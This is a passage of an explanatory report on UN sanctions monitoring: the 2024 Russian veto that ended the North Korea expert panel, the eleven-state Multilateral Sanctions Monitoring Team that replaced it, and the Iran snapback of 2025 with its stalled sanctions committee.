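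In the Peterson data, the success rate of sanctions rose to almost half when trade between the sender and the target exceeded 10% of the target's economy. For North Korea, only China has that much trade to withhold. China would be unlikely to join a purely American embargo, but it did vote for the UN's.

*Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) tested which explanations for the success of sanctions held up across many statistical models. The two that did so consistently were the involvement of an international institution and severe costs for the target. Roughly, the UN provides the first and the dollar provides the second. But this is only a correlation, and governments may find it easier to get an institution's support for sanctions that were likely to work anyway.

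All of these estimates are old. The Consortium finished its statistical database in 2013, before the much heavier North Korea sanctions of 2016 and 2017. The Graduate Institute's *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases* lists an update for 2025–26.

### Does the dollar need the UN?

This record can be read as showing that the United States enforces the sanctions and the UN makes that enforcement look legitimate. *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)* (Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues, 2018) notes that states rely on UN sanctions to legitimate their own. Banco Delta Asia supports this reading, since the panic in Macau began before the UN had any sanctions on North Korea.

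Iran provides a stronger test, because there the United States could make most international banks and companies comply without a UN resolution and against its allies' wishes. In May 2018 it left the 2015 nuclear agreement and brought back its own sanctions, although the UN had lifted most of its measures. The EU wanted the agreement to survive and forbade European companies to obey the American sanctions. Large European companies left Iran anyway, and within two years Iran's oil exports had fallen further than they had in 2012.

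The other reading is that American financial power is so intrusive that other countries tolerate it only when the UN has approved the goal. In 2010 European governments helped enforce the sanctions on Iran, but after 2018 they looked for ways around them. Chinese refineries kept buying Iranian oil through small companies and banks that had little to lose from being cut off from the American financial system, and Iran's exports later recovered. Each time the United States acts alone, it gives other countries another reason to build payment systems that avoid the dollar.

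The evidence fits the first reading better for large banks and the second for governments. A bank with a New York account will usually obey Washington whatever the Council says. A government that has to search ships, expel agents or give up cheap oil has more freedom to refuse, and a UN resolution makes refusing harder to justify. However, the UN risks its standing by lending its name. The Consortium found that sanctions had harmed the Council's legitimacy and authority in 39% of episodes.

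After Russia ended the North Korea panel in 2024, some American analysts thought allies could replace much of what the UN had provided. *Russia's Veto* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that an enlarged G7 could be "an imperfect but still effective substitute", although it concedes that the group's decisions lack the Council's authority. The G7 countries have most of the banks that North Korea's suppliers need for dollar and euro payments, but they do not control the Chinese and Russian ports where much of the North's trade arrives.

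## North Korea: the 2024 veto and the eleven-state team that replaced the panel

The Security Council created the North Korea panel in June 2009, in resolution 1874, after North Korea's second nuclear test. The sanctions had no end date, but the panel's mandate expired every spring unless the Council renewed it. Russia voted to create the panel, and the Council renewed it unanimously every year through March 2023, including in March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

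The panel published twenty reports, the last 615 pages long. Most states accepted the reports as impartial and reliable, according to *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea*, an International Crisis Group briefing (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024). Many governments used them to improve their customs and export controls, and companies used them to check their trading partners.

Relations inside the panel were worse. The five permanent members, Japan and South Korea always had one expert each, so seven of the eight experts came from countries with a large stake in the dispute. The Chinese and Russian experts regularly challenged their colleagues' evidence, and in 2021 the Chinese expert added dissenting footnotes to a report. In 2023 a report leaked before the Council had received it, and Chinese officials questioned whether the experts respected confidentiality. Russia tried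 to narrow the panel's work at that year's renewal, as *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024) describes, but still voted to renew it.

### Two earlier vetoes

By then Russia and China had stopped accepting new sanctions on North Korea. In May 2022 they vetoed a resolution that would have cut the country's permitted fuel imports by a quarter. No resolution on North Korea had been vetoed since the sanctions began in 2006. All the existing measures and the panel stayed in place.

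Russia's veto on Mali in August 2023 did more damage than its North Korea veto, because the Mali sanctions themselves had to be renewed every year. Mali's military government wanted them lifted, and the panel of experts had reported on the Wagner Group, a Russian paramilitary company fighting alongside the Malian army. After the veto, Russia proposed keeping the sanctions for one final year but ending the panel immediately. No other Council member voted for this, so both the sanctions and the panel ended.

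The Russian text suggests that the investigators bothered Moscow more than the sanctions did. If Moscow had mainly wanted to help Mali's leaders, it would have had less reason to offer another year of travel bans and asset freezes.

### The panel investigates a permanent member

North Korea began shipping ammunition to Russia for the war in Ukraine around September 2023. By buying it, Russia broke the UN arms embargo it had voted for. The panel's report of 7 March 2024 covered this trade in thirty paragraphs and described the movements of several Russian-flagged cargo ships suspected of carrying the weapons.

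The report was cautious. The panel admitted it had trouble getting solid information about the scale of the trade, and even included an allegation that Ukrainian forces had used a North Korean missile system. But the experts were clearly becoming more interested in Ukraine, and their next report would probably have contained more about Russia.

The United States had circulated a resolution to renew the panel on 26 February. After three rounds of talks it put the text under a silence procedure, in which a draft stands unless a member objects by a deadline. China and Russia objected on 18 March, and again on 21 March to a revised text. The United States scheduled a vote for the next day, postponed it to allow more talks, and put the same text to a vote on 28 March. The table, based on Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024), shows what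 members had asked for.

| Request | Made by | What the final draft offered |
|---|---|---|
| All North Korea sanctions to expire unless renewed each year | Russia | A statement that the Council was prepared to review the sanctions by 30 April 2025 |
| No midterm report from the panel | China | A confidential midterm report, with an oral briefing for all UN members |
| The committee to endorse the panel's reports before the Council gets them | China | Nothing |
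| The committee to report to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90 | China | Accepted |
| Confirmation that the panel may report on single incidents, such as a missile launch | South Korea | A request to keep the committee "informed" of violations |

Russia's request for an annual expiry date on the sanctions was by far the largest, because it would have let Russia end them all with a single veto. By agreeing, the United States would have saved the panel for twelve months but put the whole sanctions regime at risk.

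China's proposal on endorsement would have preserved the panel but made it much less useful, because any committee member accused in a report could have kept that report from the Council.

Washington, Tokyo and Seoul made most of their concessions to China, whose companies often appeared in the panel's reports. They hoped China would talk Russia out of a veto, or at least vote for the renewal. But according to Green and colleagues, Chinese diplomats seemed surprised by Russia's demand for an expiry date and argued that they had no leverage to stop a veto.

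### The vote of 28 March

Thirteen members voted for the renewal, Russia voted against and China abstained. The UN's official meeting summary, *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, records their stated reasons.

The Russian ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, said that the sanctions had lost touch with reality. He argued that they had not achieved their aims or encouraged talks, that they were a heavy burden on ordinary North Koreans, and that the Council had no procedure for adjusting them. He accused the panel of serving the West by repeating biased information and analysing newspaper headlines and poor-quality photographs. After the vote he added that NATO members wanted the panel so that they could use it to make unfounded claims about Russia.

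China's representative made a similar case against the sanctions but did not attack the panel. He said sanctions should serve a political settlement and should not be "set in stone". China supported an annual review and asked members to consider a draft that it and Russia had proposed in 2021 to relax the sanctions on humanitarian grounds.

The United States replied that Russia was silencing the panel because it had begun to report on Russia's violations. South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera "to avoid being caught red-handed". Malta pointed out that the draft already contained significant compromises. Criticism also came from outside the West and its allies, with Guyana, Ecuador and Sierra Leone regretting the veto. Algeria, which had voted for the renewal, urged the others to keep looking for common ground.

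Some of the Russian case was reasonable. The sanctions had not stopped the nuclear programme, and sanctions that any permanent member can prolong are hard to adjust. Nebenzia exaggerated when he said that only North Korea faced open-ended sanctions, because those on the Islamic State and Al-Qaida have no end date either. Ending the panel addressed none of these complaints, because it left North Koreans under the same restrictions.

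A more charitable explanation is that Russia was bargaining. The sanctions never expire, so the panel's renewal was the only vote each year for which the other members needed Russia's consent, which made it a natural time to ask for changes to the sanctions. Russia did ask for the sanctions to have an expiry date before it threatened a veto. It suggested the idea again in April but gave up when few members were interested.

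The timing counts against this explanation. The sanctions were just as open-ended in 2022 and 2023, when Russia voted to renew the panel. By 2024 Russia was buying North Korean weapons and the panel was investigating the purchases. Many diplomats concluded that Moscow had planned a veto from the start and made a demand it knew the United States would refuse. Russia probably had more than one motive, since it had also become more hostile to sanctions in general, but the panel's investigation of its weapons purchases is the best explanation for why it vetoed the renewal that spring.

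In the *Joint Statement Following Russia’s Veto of the Mandate Renewal* (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, 2024), Japan, the United States, Britain, France and South Korea said Russia had used its veto to end both the North Korea and Mali panels because of its growing military relationships with the countries under sanctions.

### What ended and what stayed

The panel kept working until it closed on 30 April 2024. That month, three of its experts went to Ukraine to examine the remains of a missile that had hit the city of Kharkiv in January. They reported to the committee that the missile was a North Korean Hwasong-11 and that its transfer to Russia had broken the arms embargo. Reuters published their findings the day before the panel closed.

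The veto ended only the panel's mandate. The asset freezes, the arms embargo, the limits on fuel and the ban on North Korean workers abroad stayed in force, and every UN member still had a legal duty to apply them. The 1718 Committee continued, with the same power to list names and grant exemptions.

In theory the committee could have taken over some of the panel's work, because it is allowed to collect evidence from governments, UN agencies and private researchers. But Russia or China could stop the chair from inviting an outside expert to speak, and by August 2026 the dispute over appointments had left the committee without a chair. It could still agree on small matters, such as the change to Mansudae's entry that November.

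Two research groups, the Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights and Data Desk, found in June 2026 that North Korea's banned coal exports had recovered without UN monitoring, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). The end of the panel may have contributed, since smugglers had less reason to fear exposure. But the coal travels through China and Russia, and Russia was moving closer to North Korea for other reasons at the same time, so the recovery does not show how much the panel had held back the trade. North Korea had also exceeded the fuel cap every year while the panel was monitoring it.

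### Choosing a replacement

Diplomats had begun to discuss alternatives before the veto. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, could have created a monitoring body. It had set up investigations of human rights abuses in Syria and elsewhere, though never one on sanctions. Some Western states suggested this in early April 2024, but Japan and South Korea doubted that enough countries would support it. Many governments in Africa and Latin America see North Korea as a distant problem and did not want to quarrel with China and Russia over it. A body approved by a narrow majority could have looked weaker than one set up without a vote.

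A group outside the UN would not need anyone's vote. Green and colleagues thought such a group might be the best available option, but suggested an office in a neutral country with staff from states not allied with the US. That would have made it harder to dismiss the group as an American project.

On 16 October 2024, eleven governments announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which would investigate violations of the North Korea sanctions and publish its findings. They were the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States) plus Australia, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea. The membership was close to the enlarged G7 that CSIS had proposed after the veto. The other ten members are all allies or close partners of the United States. The team's steering committee held its first meeting in Washington in February 2025.

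The member governments provide much of the evidence, including intelligence and satellite images, and combine it with material from companies, researchers and the press. Each report covers one main subject, and the members publish it when they are ready.

### Arms and troops for Russia

The team's first report, MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), came out on 29 May 2025 and covered the subject the panel had been investigating when it ended. It says North Korea had sent Russia more than 20,000 containers of munitions and related goods since September 2023. In 2024, North Korea sent at least 100 ballistic missiles, more than 200 heavy artillery pieces and other vehicles, and up to 9 million artillery and rocket rounds. Over 11,000 North Korean soldiers went to Russia late that year, and another 3,000 or more followed in early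 2025.

In return, according to the report, Russia supplied air defence equipment, electronic jammers and battlefield data that helped North Korea make its missiles more accurate. Russia also sent more fuel than the cap allows, and let two North Korean banks on the UN list make payments through rouble accounts in South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia. Because those payments are in roubles, American control of dollar payments does little to stop them.

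The quality of the evidence varies. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, had examined the wreckage of several missiles in Ukraine and identified them as North Korean from their design and Korean lettering on the parts. One part carried the number 113, which probably stands for 2024 in the North Korean calendar and would mean the missile was used within months of being made. The troop deployment is also well established, because Russia and North Korea both acknowledged it in April 2025, a month before the report appeared.

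The ammunition figures are much less certain. The report attributes the 9 million rounds to an unnamed "MSMT participating state". It also cites the Open Source Centre, a research group that estimated from public data that Russian ships had delivered 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025. The government's figure is 1.6 to 2.1 times as high, although it covers a much shorter period. That figure may include small mortar rounds that the researchers left out, but the report does not explain the difference.

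The report also attributes most of its other claims to "an MSMT participating state". This presumably protects intelligence sources, but a reader cannot tell whether two claims come from the same government or whether any other member checked them. The UN's lawyers at least advised panels to find a second source.

### Stolen money and workers abroad

The second report, of 22 October 2025, covered cybercrime. North Korean hackers stole at least $1.65 billion in cryptocurrency from January to September 2025, according to The Star's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025). About 85% of that came from a single theft in February from the exchange Bybit. The team put the 2024 total at $1.2 billion. In January 2026 the US State Department said North Korea had since stolen another $400 million, bringing the 2025 total to more than $2 billion, as Global Sanctions reports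 in *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

The report also described North Koreans who use false identities to get remote jobs in information technology. They typically earn $3,500 to $10,000 a month, and most of that goes to the state. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* calls the report one of the most detailed accounts of these operations. It especially praises the evidence that some of the workers also took part in thefts. In one 2024 case, people who were probably IT workers stole $62.5 million from an online game and then had trouble moving the money.

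But the article also found the report hard to use. The team described many ways of laundering money without showing how they fit together or which middlemen matter most. An investigator at a large bank may be able to work that out, but a small country's regulator may not have the staff.

The third report appeared on 16 September 2026 and covered North Korean overseas workers in general, whom all countries should have sent home by December 2019. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 of them were still working in at least 17 countries, and that they earned the North Korean government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The government takes 80 to 90% of their wages. Some of the workers in Russia build military drones. MSMT accuses the Russian government of using a visa scheme to disguise workers as students.

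The estimate of the number of workers is less precise than it looks. China accounts for 20,000 to 70,000 of them and Russia for 15,000 to 30,000, which leaves only about 600 to 1,280 in the other countries combined. Including those small numbers makes the total seem exact, although the range for China alone spans 50,000. The income estimate is also hard to reconcile with the number of workers. According to the report, a worker in Russia earns about $7,500 a year, usually more than one in China. Even at that rate, 35,600 workers, the low end of the estimate, would earn $267 million, well below the lowest income estimate. Highly paid IT workers could make up the difference, but they would have to earn a large part of the total.

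The panel's last report had put the number of workers at more than 100,000, in about 40 countries. The fall to 17 countries could mean that governments sent workers home, or that the team counts differently or has fewer sources, but the two reports are not enough to tell which.

### How the team compares with the panel

The table sets out the formal differences.

| | UN panel | MSMT |
|---|---|---|
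| Basis | Security Council resolution | Joint statement by eleven governments |
| Investigators | Eight experts appointed by the Secretary-General | Member governments |
| Role for China and Russia | An expert each, and seats on the committee | None |
| Reports | Usually two a year, across all the sanctions | Three in the first two years, each on one main subject |
| Main way to end it | One veto at renewal | Members withdrawing or losing interest |

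The team has reported more slowly than the panel did. The first MSMT report came thirteen months after the panel ended, and the third came eleven months after the second. On its usual schedule, the panel would have published at least four reports by September 2026, each covering coal, shipping, luxury goods and missile parts. The team has not yet devoted a report to any of these subjects.

On the other hand, no Chinese or Russian expert can hold up a finding. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* predicted in 2025 that the team would be more open about violations in those two countries, but that members might hold back to protect their trade with China or peace talks with Russia. The first prediction has proved accurate, since all three reports cover Russia or China at length. Outsiders can't check the second, because a finding the members agreed to leave out would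 not appear anywhere.

The absence of Chinese and Russian experts also has drawbacks. They were often obstructive, but when they signed a report, it was hard for their governments to call it Western propaganda. They had also forced their colleagues to defend weak evidence. Nobody on the team has a comparable reason to object to a claim about North Korea. A sceptical colleague might have questioned the figure of 9 million rounds, for example.

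The team's access to governments is harder to judge. It cannot write to them in the Security Council's name, and a 38 North article predicted that neutral governments would ignore the team. But governments had often ignored the panel's letters too. Before its third report, the team gave 35 countries notice and a chance to reply, and it printed the answers it considered new and substantive.

*Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) reports that several governments outside the team responded to the 2025 report. Argentina opened an investigation into a woman suspected of laundering IT workers' pay and froze some assets. Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger of identity documents. Laos confirmed that 19 of the North Koreans named in the report had entered the country and said all had left by 2025, but denied that several of the companies existed.

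This is the best evidence that the team can replace part of what the panel did, because none of these governments belongs to it. But the cases are few and fairly easy. Argentina and Pakistan risked little by investigating local people for fraud, whereas a government that employs North Korean builders would have to give up cheap labour. They may also have been responding to the United States rather than to the team. Greig's article wrongly calls the 2025 study a UN report, and some officials may have made the same mistake.

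### The sanctions of October 2026

The team's first report recommended that its members seek more UN listings, but the 1718 Committee has not agreed to any. The members have used their own sanctions lists instead.

On 12 October 2026 the EU sanctioned three people and four organisations, including Samolet Group, a Russian property developer, and a North Korean technician whom the EU accused of helping Russia use North Korean missiles, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets alleged North Korea-Russia arms trade in expanded sanctions crackdown* (2026). Ten other European countries, including Norway, Serbia and Ukraine, later aligned with the decision. Australia sanctioned two men and two organisations on 23 October over cybercrime and IT work. On 28 October the United States sanctioned ten people and one organisation involved in placing North Korean IT workers, according to the U.S. Department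 of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*.

That makes 22 new entries in one month, while the UN list had hardly changed in eight years. In the *Joint Statement on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (DPRK) Sanctions* (Global Affairs Canada, 2026), the members and the EU said that the new sanctions "build on" the team's reporting. This is probably true of some of the sanctions, since the targets match the subjects of the three reports.

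But the team may not have discovered these people. American authorities were already looking for both of Australia's targets, and the FBI had offered $5 million for information leading to the arrest of one of them, as Nasz Dziennik reports in *Australia objęła sankcjami osoby i podmioty z Korei Płn* (2026). Australia could have listed them without any report. Members also supply the information the team publishes, so a member that cites a report to justify a sanction may be citing its own intelligence.

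These lists also lack the worldwide legal force of a UN listing. Samolet, for example, can still do business in Russia, where the authorities do not intend to enforce an EU asset freeze.

The arrangement also depends on continued US interest. 38 North warned in 2025 that President Trump, who had spoken warmly of his relationship with Kim Jong Un, might neglect the team. He had not done so by October 2026, even though his government was trying to restart talks with North Korea. If those talks succeed, the United States could offer to stop publishing reports or adding names to sanctions lists, and the other ten members would find it hard to continue without American intelligence.

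### Is the team legal, and does it have any authority?

North Korea has repeatedly denounced the team. In January 2026 it called the team's activities "illegal" and irrelevant to the UN, according to Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*. After the third report, it called the team an American-backed "ghost group" that was unlawfully interfering in its economic relations with other countries, as Hou reports in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* (2026). It said in response to the October statement that the sanctions were a "strategic failure" and would never work.

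The charge that the team is illegal is weak. Governments routinely collect and publish information about each other, and nothing in the UN Charter reserves sanctions monitoring for the UN. The team does not claim any power to bind or punish anyone. North Korea would have a better argument against the sanctions that the team's members later impose on their own authority, because many countries, including China and Russia, consider such sanctions unlawful without the Council's approval. But the United States and the EU were imposing them long before the team existed.

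The members argue that the resolutions still bind everyone and that somebody has to report on whether states obey them. They also concede in their own statements that the team is second best. On the day the third report came out, they asked the Council to restore the panel "in the same strength and structure", in a text reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *September 16, 2026* (2026). They had made the same request with the second report, in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on the Report Covering DPRK Cyber and IT Worker Activities* (2025).

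Doubts about the team's authority are more serious because they extend beyond North Korea. Security Council Report wrote in August 2026 that some Council members appear to feel the team carries less weight than a body with a Council mandate. It suggested that the team admit more countries and explain more about how it works. Team members could also present their findings to the Council at an informal meeting, which needs no vote.

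A broader membership would probably help most. The third report names ten African countries as hosts of North Korean workers, but the team has no member from Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. A government in one of those regions might take a finding more seriously if a neighbour had checked it. But few governments there would gain much from joining, and they would risk annoying China, the largest trading partner of many of them. The team still had eleven members when they issued their joint statement in October 2026, two years after founding it.

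## Iran: how a committee and panel restored on paper were kept from working

In September 2025, the snapback procedure restored the UN sanctions on Iran and, on paper, the 1737 Committee and its panel of experts. Diplomats had designed the procedure ten years earlier so that no veto could stop the sanctions from returning. Unlike the North Korea panel, which worked for nearly fifteen years before a veto ended it, the restored Iran panel never had any experts.

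### How snapback gets around the veto

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the agreement in resolution 2231 and lifted its earlier sanctions. Western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the agreement, but Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to do that.

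Resolution 2231 therefore changed the question on which the Council would vote.

1. A participant in the agreement notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant. This starts a 30-day clock.
2. If no Council member has proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. Like any other resolution, it needs nine votes and no veto.
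4. If the Council has not adopted it when the 30 days are up, the old sanctions apply again.

A veto at the third step can only end the sanctions relief. Britain or France could complain about Iran and then veto the resolution that would have kept the sanctions lifted, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions returning. Snapback would have expired with Resolution 2231, which was due to end on 18 October 2025.

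France, Germany and Britain sent their notification on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before that deadline. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) describes how they accused Iran of holding more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit, and of running thousands of advanced centrifuges. They also complained that Iran had restricted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states are using nuclear material for weapons. They had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran let the inspectors back in, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. In September, Iran reached an agreement with the IAEA on inspections, but it set no deadlines, and the three governments let the process continue.

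South Korea held the Council's presidency in September, so it had to introduce the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it. Nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. Pakistan told the Council that the region could not afford further tensions, according to UN Press' *10,001st Meeting*, and supported a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend resolution 2231 for six months. That proposal failed on 26 September with the same votes. Neither resolution came close to the nine votes it needed, so the Western permanent members did not have to use their vetoes. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

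### Two readings of the law

Russia and China say that none of this had any legal effect. Russia gave a full version of the argument at a Council meeting on 9 June 2026, recorded in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026). It said that the three European governments had lost the right to use snapback because they had repeatedly broken the 2015 agreement themselves, and that they had gone to the Council without first using the agreement's procedure for settling disputes. On this reading, their letter was not a valid notification, the vote of 19 September changed nothing, and Resolution 2231 expired on schedule, ending the Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme. China added that the Council had never reached a consensus on whether the three governments were entitled to use snapback.

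France replied that they had followed the two paragraphs of resolution 2231 that set out snapback, and that the Council had rejected the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted "via clear vote". Six sanctions resolutions from 2006 to 2010 therefore applied again. The UN Secretariat and the IAEA treat them as in force. Russia accuses the Secretariat of breaking the UN Charter's rules on impartial staff by putting the committee's website and sanctions list back online.

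The text of resolution 2231 favours the Europeans, because it depends on what a participant "believes" and does not require anyone to approve the complaint before the countdown starts. The three governments had also stayed in the agreement. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, most of the Council, including the Europeans, refused to accept its notification because it had left. China's point about consensus is weak, since snapback was meant to work without one.

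The argument about the dispute procedure is more serious. Under the 2015 agreement, a complaining government is supposed to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust that procedure first. The Europeans began the procedure in January 2020, but the participants disagreed about whether the Europeans had finished it. No judge above the Council can decide such a question, so each government acts on its own reading.

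### A committee that could not act

Some analysts had anticipated the next problem. In September 2025 Behnam Ben Taleblu of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours strong pressure on Iran, told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge snapback by whether Western governments could recreate a panel of experts.

Snapback had restored the text of the old resolutions, but the previous panel's experts had left nearly ten years earlier and the 1737 Committee had no chair. Appointing new experts required consensus in the committee, so Russia and China, which denied that the committee existed, could still block its decisions.

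By 8 June 2026, more than eight months after it was restored, the committee had not met once, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). Rosemary DiCarlo, the head of the UN's political department, had proposed eight experts for the panel, and the United States had proposed an update to the sanctions list. The committee had approved neither proposal, apparently because Russia and China were opposed.

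The committee was also supposed to report to the Council every 90 days. The first deadline, in December 2025, passed without a report. In March 2026 the United States, as Council president, wrote a draft, and Russia and China objected to it. They objected again in June, to a draft by Colombia. An American representative called the June draft "entirely factual". Much of it recorded that the committee had not met or approved anything.

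The committee did let 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze go through. Security Council Report had counted nine by March. Russia and China answered each request with a letter saying that they did not recognise the committee, but nobody objected to the exemptions themselves. Russia and China had little reason to object, because an exemption releases Iranian money.

These requests are also some of the best evidence that the restored sanctions had an effect, because a government that asks permission to release Iranian money is treating the freeze as law. But 13 requests cannot show how many of the UN's 193 members were applying the sanctions, and finding that out was part of the missing panel's job.

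Russia and China could not stop the Council from discussing the committee. On 12 March and again on 9 June, Russia demanded a vote on whether to hold the meeting. Such votes are procedural, so they cannot be vetoed, and both times the Council voted eleven to two to go ahead. With no report to discuss, members could only make speeches. Russia promised in its June speech to keep resisting any attempt to revive the panel.

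### How one committee held up all the others

The dispute also spread to committees unrelated to Iran. Each year the new and continuing elected members agree on who will chair each committee, then send the list to the five permanent members for approval. Members treat the list as a package, so a dispute over one chair can delay every appointment.

In 2025 that delay lasted almost five months. Security Council Report's *A Second Year of Delays in the Allocation of Subsidiary Body Chairs* (2026) explains why the next one was longer. The permanent members received a proposed list of chairs for 2026 by October 2025 but did not respond until late December. The United States apparently opposed Colombia's bid to chair the Haiti committee because of tensions between President Trump and Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro. Colombia gave up the bid, and several members thought they could finish the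 allocation in January.

Disagreement over the Iran committee then held up the list. Russia and China would not accept one that included the committee, while the United States, Britain and France insisted on including it.

Colombia proposed a way around this. The fifteen Council members would first agree informally on a chair for the 1737 Committee on Iran. The committee would then meet and appoint that person, as a 1998 procedural note allows. Finally, the Council would publish a list of the other committees' chairs, without mentioning Iran. Most members seem to have accepted the plan, including the three Western permanent members, who had previously opposed separating Iran from the rest. Russia and China did not, because it involved a meeting of the 1737 Committee.

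Each side blamed the other. Russia said in June that European members were holding the Council hostage by insisting on the Iran committee. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group told Massoud in August that Russia, with implicit Chinese support, was retaliating for the return of the sanctions. Russia's complaint is partly fair, because either side could have unblocked the other committees by giving way on Iran. But the Western members had accepted a compromise that Russia and China rejected.

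### What the monthly presidents did instead

A 2023 rule gives the chairs' duties to the Council's president if members have not agreed on chairs by 1 January. The rule covers only January, but in 2025 and 2026 members informally let later presidents continue. The presidents processed requests for exemptions and new listings. Between March and the end of June they also chaired seven informal meetings on panels' reports, including those on Libya, Yemen and Haiti. Britain and China each briefed the Council on the North Korea committee during their presidencies.

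A president already has a full-time job running the Council and hands over after a month. A president may also refuse a task for political reasons. China, which presided in May 2026, chose not to circulate the Iran committee's draft report, so members had to wait until Colombia circulated it in June.

The presidents mostly handled only urgent business. UN agencies could not brief the sanctions committees, and many committees stopped explaining their panels' findings to countries outside the Council. A working group on children in armed conflict had a backlog of seven country reports from 2025, including those on South Sudan, Syria and Myanmar. Nobody had time to follow one conflict closely and visit the countries involved, as a good chair does. Some members apparently did not want the presidents to do more, because everyone would feel less pressure to reach an agreement if the committees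 ran normally.

UN Transcripts' *Implementation of the note by the President of the Security Council* (2026) records several changes that members and outside experts proposed at a Council debate in August. Shamala Kandiah Thompson, the director of Security Council Report, suggested appointing uncontested chairs at once and negotiating only over the others. She also suggested letting chairs keep their posts for two years and giving each committee a vice-chair who stays on the Council and can take over. Security Council Report has also raised the idea of assigning chairs by alphabetical order, regional rotation or lot. The ten elected members asked for a clearer emergency arrangement that would last beyond January.

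Appointing the uncontested chairs separately would probably help most. It could have given the other fourteen sanctions committees their chairs in January 2026, but it would not have helped the Iran committee. Drawing lots would not have helped that committee either, because members would first have had to agree on whether to include it in the draw. The Council also normally changes its working methods by consensus, so Russia and China would have to accept any such change.

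The Iran committee still had no chair in mid-September, two weeks before the Council's target date for agreeing on the 2027 chairs. The newly elected members had not been able to start negotiating because they did not know which posts would be vacant.

### The referral and the veto of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Council for breaking its nuclear obligations. China, Russia and Niger voted against. According to FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), this was the first such referral in 20 years.

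The board's two main complaints were that Iran had kept inspectors out of most of its nuclear sites for more than a year and had refused for several years to answer questions about older, undeclared nuclear work. The inspectors had lost track of Iran's uranium after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. That uranium included about 440 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from the 90% that weapons usually need.

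A second and much longer war had begun with American and Israeli strikes in February 2026. Iran said it could not let inspectors in because the bombed sites were unsafe, fighting was continuing and it had no agreement with the United States on restoring access. The IAEA replied that none of these reasons released Iran from its legal duties. Russia blamed the lack of inspections entirely on the attacks, but the attacks do not explain why Iran failed to answer questions the IAEA had been asking long before they began.

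After the previous referral, in 2006, the Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran within the year and created the 1737 Committee to run them. This time the Council met the day after the referral, and Western members tried to get the committee working again. Russia and China opposed this too (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). The American representative, Jennifer Locetta, said that Washington would discuss options with its partners (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*).

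The committee has no end date, but resolution 1929 gives its panel a one-year term. Members who accept the snapback counted that year from the day the resolution came back into force, so by their count the panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September. The United States proposed extending it for another year, and the Council voted on 17 September.

The table shows how the Council voted on Iran at each stage.

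| Date | Question | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Keep the sanctions lifted | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed, too few votes |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend resolution 2231 for six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed, too few votes |
| 12 March 2026 | Hold a meeting on the committee | 11 | 2 | 2 | Passed |
| 9 June 2026 | Hold a meeting on the committee | 11 | 2 | 2 | Passed |
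| 17 September 2026 | Renew the panel for a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |

In all three votes of 2026, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The other eleven members' votes were enough to hold a meeting about the Iran sanctions, but not to keep anyone investigating violations of them.

The veto changed less than the North Korea veto did, because there was no working panel to close. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Council had failed all year to agree on the experts. If the renewal had passed, Russia and China could have kept rejecting candidates for another year.

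### Why Russia and China blocked the panel

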